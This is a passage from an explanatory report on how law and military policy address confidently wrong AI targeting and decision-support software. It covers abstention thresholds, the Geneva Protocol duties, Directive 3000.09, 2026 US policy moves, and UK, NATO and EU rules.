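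The most cautious fallback is for the system to abstain, but staff must then review the images it rejects. If monitors rejected 41% of images, as they did in the landing study, a system that received 10,000 images a day would leave about 4,100 for people to examine. The reviewers would also need better evidence than the software had, because cloud that hides a truck from the classifier also hides it from an analyst looking at the same image.

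A second source can provide that evidence if it doesn't share the first one's faults. For a suspected missile launcher, the second source could be a radar image or a report from the ground. Another classifier trained on the same photographs would be a poor choice, because it may make the same mistake.

The third option is to add a simpler system that can override the learned one. Hodge and colleagues describe a design for autonomous machines in which software calculates whether the learned controller could soon cause an unsafe situation and, if so, switches control to a separate safety controller. This works best when engineers can define an unsafe situation precisely, such as getting too close to an obstacle. A simple program could block a strike recommendation whenever the coordinates fall near a registered school, but no simple program can decide whether a vehicle is hostile. The block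 would also fail to protect schools that are missing from the register or listed at the wrong location.

### When does abstaining cost less than acting?

The choice between acting and abstaining depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and on the cost of each outcome. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is wrong, and $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong answer. Abstaining has a cost $D$ if the answer was right, for example because a real launcher escapes, and $W$ if it was wrong, mostly for the analyst's time. If acting on a right answer costs nothing, abstaining is cheaper on average when

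$$(1-p)D + pW < pL$$

Provided that $L$ is greater than $W$, this is the same as

$$p > \frac{D}{D+L-W}$$

If $L$ is 100, $D$ is 20 and $W$ is 1, the threshold is 20/119, or about 17%, and the unit should abstain whenever the chance of error is higher. If the target is near a hospital and the harm from a mistake, $L$, is 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.2%. Writing these values down makes a unit decide in advance how much doubt it will accept, though the figures here are invented and people will disagree about how to value a life. The law also forbids some attacks regardless of the result of the calculation.

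The rule works only if $p$ is accurate. The Air Force program's confidence of about 90% implied a 10% chance of error. With the first set of costs, acting would have an expected cost of 10 and abstaining 18.1, so the unit would act. At the true error rate of 75%, acting would have an expected cost of 75 and abstaining only 5.75, so the unit should have abstained.

Taking $p$ from tests in the same conditions is therefore safer than taking it from the confidence score. Using an upper limit on $p$ is safer still, because a system can do well on a small test by luck. Thirty test images without an error put the limit at about 10%, which is below the 17% threshold. Meeting the 0.2% threshold near a hospital would take about 1,500 images without an error. For a new sensor or region with no test results, the limit is 100%, and the rule is to abstain until someone has tested the system there or confirmed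 the target another way.

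## What do law and military policy require?

No treaty expressly forbids an army from using a classifier in a region where nobody has tested it, though doing so is very risky. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, regulates the people who plan and carry out attacks but has almost no rules about their software. Government policies do cover the software, and most require testing before use, but very few come close to requiring that a system warn its user when an input is unfamiliar.

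### Duties in planning an attack

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains the main rules on choosing targets. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States and Israel have not, but both accept that its most basic rules bind them as customary law, which comes from the consistent practice of states.

Under the principle of *distinction*, armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Article 57 adds a duty of *precaution*. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't. When in doubt, Articles 50 and 52 require them to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a school or house has no military use.

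Several of these safeguards depend on someone having doubts, and a confident wrong answer doesn't raise any. The treaty also doesn't define how much doubt is enough. When the UK ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. Substantial doubt would clearly remain about the men in the earlier example, whom a tablet rates as 59% likely to be hostile. Lawyers could disagree about whether it remains at 90%, but the debate would be pointless if the score was wrong.

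The UK also declared that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Much more checking is therefore feasible before a planned strike on a building than in the minute a Patriot crew has to identify an aircraft. These rules require people to check regardless of what the software shows, but none of them requires the software to warn anyone.

### What could a commander have known?

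The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A well-known precedent is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered the destruction of homes and infrastructure in northern Norway in 1944 because he mistakenly believed Soviet troops were close behind him. In 1948, a US tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him on other charges but acquitted him on this one because his belief was reasonable given what he knew.

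Suppose a commander approves a strike on an object that software has labelled a tank with a score of 90%, and it turns out to be a combine harvester. The mistake might count as reasonable if the developers had told the unit that the software worked well and nobody had time to look at the original image. It would be harder to excuse if the unit had received test records covering only another region, because those records would have been a warning even though the screen showed none. It would be harder still if the unit had read a report that the same software had mislabelled two harvesters the week before.

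Criminal liability for such mistakes is narrow. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, so an honest mistake does not qualify, even if it was careless. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, so a commander who knew that a system was unreliable and used it anyway might have been liable there.

A state is responsible for violations by its forces, even if no individual committed a crime. But lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake excuses the state as well as the individual. That question matters most when the organisation has the right information but it never reaches the person who decides, as with the analyst's note about the Minab school.

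These rules give armed forces a perverse incentive to leave detectors out. A detector that flags 585 images a day, 85% of them wrongly, creates a record of each flag that an investigator could later compare with the strikes. A commander who attacked after a flag would have to explain why, while one whose software never raised flags could more easily claim not to have known. But once detectors are cheap and reliable, installing one is arguably a feasible precaution, and leaving it out could break the law. The treaty doesn't settle how long before an attack the duty to take precautions begins, so it is unclear whether the duty covers design choices.

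### Does advisory software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires each state that joins to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" it develops or acquires. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty doesn't define "weapon", "means" or "method of warfare". Few states are known to carry out such reviews systematically. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

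The main argument against reviewing decision-support software is that it doesn't injure anyone, because a person decides whether to attack. If everything that informs an attack needed a review, lawyers would have to examine maps and weather forecasts. The argument for reviewing it is that "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and that targeting software can strongly influence whom an army attacks. Maven also passes fire orders to artillery units after a person approves them, so it is closer to a weapon than a map is.

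A sensible test would be whether the software's errors could directly change who or what gets attacked. Under this test, Maven and Lavender would need a review, but a payroll chatbot would not. A chatbot that summarises intelligence is harder to classify. People wouldn't normally call it a weapon, but the report on the Chinese ship's cargo shows that its answers can prompt a military operation.

Even a thorough review could miss the problem if lawyers conducted it only once, before the software entered service. Retraining can later change how a classifier behaves on unfamiliar inputs, and a unit can move from desert to jungle. The words "in some or all circumstances" in Article 36 would allow lawyers to approve a system only for the conditions in which testers have measured its errors, and to review it again when those conditions change. The article doesn't require the system to warn its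 user, and it doesn't mention testing, though without test results a lawyer can hardly judge whether a classifier distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

### The ICRC's position and the opposing view

The ICRC holds that people must make legal judgements, such as whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm, and that technical indicators can't replace those judgements. Commanders may use software as one source of information. But commanders who rely on a single system's output to decide whether a target is lawful are unlikely to meet their obligation to assess all available information.

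The ICRC also wants armed forces to design and use these systems so that users can understand and challenge the output, compare it with another source and take the time they need. It warns about tools that combine several analyses into one recommendation, because the user's only remaining decision may be whether to trust the tool. To use such a tool lawfully, the user needs a way to assess its limits "in the specific context of use". A competence alert would be one way to do this, though the ICRC doesn't specifically call for one. Its position is influential but not binding.

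The US government, by contrast, has generally maintained in UN talks on autonomous weapons that existing law is adequate. In a 2018 paper, it argued that new technology can reduce civilian harm, for example by showing commanders more accurately where civilians are. A supporter of this view could add that commanders can't inspect the reasoning of an informant or a tired analyst either, and the law has never required them to. Demanding more from software could deprive commanders of a tool that makes fewer mistakes than people do.

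Both sides agree that people remain responsible, but differ on how far the law should influence the software's design. The US argument is fairly strong when a system works in tested conditions, because the commander can rely on its measured error rate. It is much weaker when conditions change. A commander may have learned how far to trust a particular informant, but a classifier's good record in the desert is weak evidence of its accuracy in a jungle. The commander then needs the information about the system's limits that the ICRC wants armed forces to provide.

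### Directive 3000.09 and the 2020 principles

The best-known US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. FAS reported in 2012 that the original version aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". Its definition of failure included decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations, so it clearly covered something like distribution shift. The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense noted when the 2023 version came out.

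US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't necessarily have to approve each shot. Before use, testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, they must test it again.

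Two of the directive's provisions come close to requiring a warning. The first says that if a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator. This resembles a duty to abstain, but it works best for limits that a machine can measure, such as time and position. If a weapon mistook a harvester for a tank with high confidence, the mistake would not trigger a stop. The second provision requires the operator's display to be easy to understand and to give feedback on the system's status. An indicator that the software is running might satisfy this requirement, even if the software can't interpret its sensor data.

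The directive applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so most decision support falls outside it. Semi-autonomous systems include weapons that find possible targets and point them out to an operator, so the directive would probably cover a vehicle detector built into a missile launcher. It would probably not cover the same detector running at a headquarters and sending planners a list of vehicles, although a wrong label could lead to the same strike.

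The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, apply to all its AI, including advisory software. One principle requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and requires the department to test it within those uses throughout its life. An all-purpose assistant seems unlikely to meet that standard. Another principle requires the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

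Detecting unintended consequences could mean building a runtime monitor or reading accident reports. An off switch helps only if the operator knows when to use it, and an operator of the Air Force's "confidently wrong" program would have had no reason to turn it off.

The Pentagon's 2024 testing manual, described earlier, comes closer because it also covers advisory software and includes testing whether users notice unexpected behaviour. But it provides for testing before or during fielding and does not require a warning each time a system operates outside its training data.

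### US policy in December 2026

US policy has since moved towards faster adoption. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office to 46 people, about half its previous size. A January 2026 AI strategy called for the department to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves very little time to test a model on even a few military tasks. The strategy described the risks of moving too slowly as greater than those of imperfect alignment.

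*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and orders standard testing methods within 120 days. It replaced a 2024 memorandum whose accompanying guidance had required agencies to test certain high-impact systems in realistic conditions and monitor them in use.

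The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That is an ambitious standard, but a system that keeps working in snow, for example, may still be unable to warn its user when it may not be working. Since no classifier works in every condition, an army needs some robustness and some ability to warn. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, a definition that doesn't require the system itself to alert anyone.

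It also ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as central to an argument in Washington over whether the existing safeguards are adequate. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a rapid revision shortened testing or limited human judgement. As of early December, no revised version seems to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the directive's contents.

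Congress may put some of these rules into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee added provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), they would write the directive's review process into law and require that:

- people can supervise a system, intervene and return it to manual control;
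- the system gives its controllers "adequate monitoring data";
- it keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- the Pentagon keeps a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The monitoring requirement comes closer to a duty to warn than anything else in these US proposals. Its value would depend on what counts as adequate monitoring. A live confidence score might qualify, even though it would have misled the Air Force's operators. A display showing that the viewing angle is outside the tested range would be much more useful. The register could also help, because a commander with access to reports of earlier errors can't easily claim that the next one was unforeseeable.

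The draft gives the operational testing office the job of making sure systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee also wants to ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from nuclear targeting. It still wants the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that the committee approved the bill 18 to 9. They write that the AI provision would effectively override the president's memorandum by preventing the Pentagon from removing people from decisions to use force. That claim is probably too strong, because "appropriate" human judgement is a flexible standard and the 2023 directive already lets some weapons select targets without further human input.

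The provisions are not yet law. Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's had only reached the committee stage. The two chambers still have to agree on one text, and the president has to sign it. If they don't finish before the new Congress begins in January 2027, the bill lapses.

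The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want to propose a commander by 7 January and have the command reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs approval from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The command's stated mission is to build and field uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply. It would mainly affect drones, so it wouldn't close the gap in the rules for advisory software.

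### Limits set by developers

Companies can also restrict how armed forces use their models. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

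*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reported in October that the dispute was still going on. In May, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Under the June memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, with waivers of up to a year. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) notes that many people see this requirement as a response to Anthropic.

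The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected leaders and commanders should decide how to defend the country, and that a supplier able to switch off a tool during an operation is itself a danger. Anthropic argues that a developer knows its model's weaknesses and shouldn't supply it for tasks the model can't do reliably. Neither position deals directly with errors that come without a warning. Anthropic's two limits wouldn't have stopped Maven from using Claude to rank targets for people to approve. And a task can be "lawful" even if the model can't do it. For example, estimating a radar's range is lawful, but the model may invent the number.

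The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would prevent an untested update from changing a system's behaviour during an operation. But a company that discovered a dangerous fault would also need approval to fix it or take the system offline.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. They would also have to report material vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding that the problem is material. The bill is mainly about security, so an ordinary wrong answer probably would not have to be reported. Any warning would go to Pentagon officials, and someone would still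 have to pass it on to the analyst using the model.

### British, NATO and international rules

Several other sets of rules cover advisory software more clearly than Directive 3000.09 does. The UK's main policy is *JSP 936*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. The table compares it with four international commitments.

| Rules | Binding? | Closest thing to a duty to warn |
|---|---|---|
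| JSP 936 (UK) | Within UK defence only | Relevant people must understand a system's outputs |
| NATO's principles of responsible use | No | Ability to detect unintended consequences |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | No | The same, plus training against automation bias |
| REAIM summit documents | No | Users should be able to understand outputs |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI | No | None |

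JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry announced in 2022. One requires developers to design systems so that people can understand their outputs. Another calls for regular checks on reliability, particularly when the ministry uses a system in a new context. Staff who followed this strictly would have to reassess a classifier before moving it from Iraq to the Philippines, but the principles don't expressly require the classifier to detect the move.

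NATO allies agreed on principles for military AI in 2021, in wording very close to the Pentagon's. AI must have well-defined uses, and allies must test it within those uses and be able to switch it off. The similarity makes it easier for allies to share systems, but it also gives NATO's rules the same gap as the American ones.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a 2023 US initiative that more than 50 states have endorsed. The US State Department's description of military AI explicitly includes decision-support systems. States that endorse the declaration should train people who use or approve AI to understand its limits and avoid automation bias. This training is useful, but it can't show an analyst which particular images the software has misread.

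REAIM is a series of international summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023. Support has weakened since then. At the summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, by 159 votes to 2. It affirms that international law applies to these systems but creates no new duties. The UN Secretary-General has called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. A treaty limited to weapons that select and attack targets on their own would leave out most decision support. That category also lacks an agreed definition, which Tan (2026) identifies as a critical gap in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

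The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to a duty to warn. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can detect anomalies and unexpected performance and stay aware of automation bias. These rules would normally cover software that helps doctors diagnose patients, but not software that helps officers choose targets, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.
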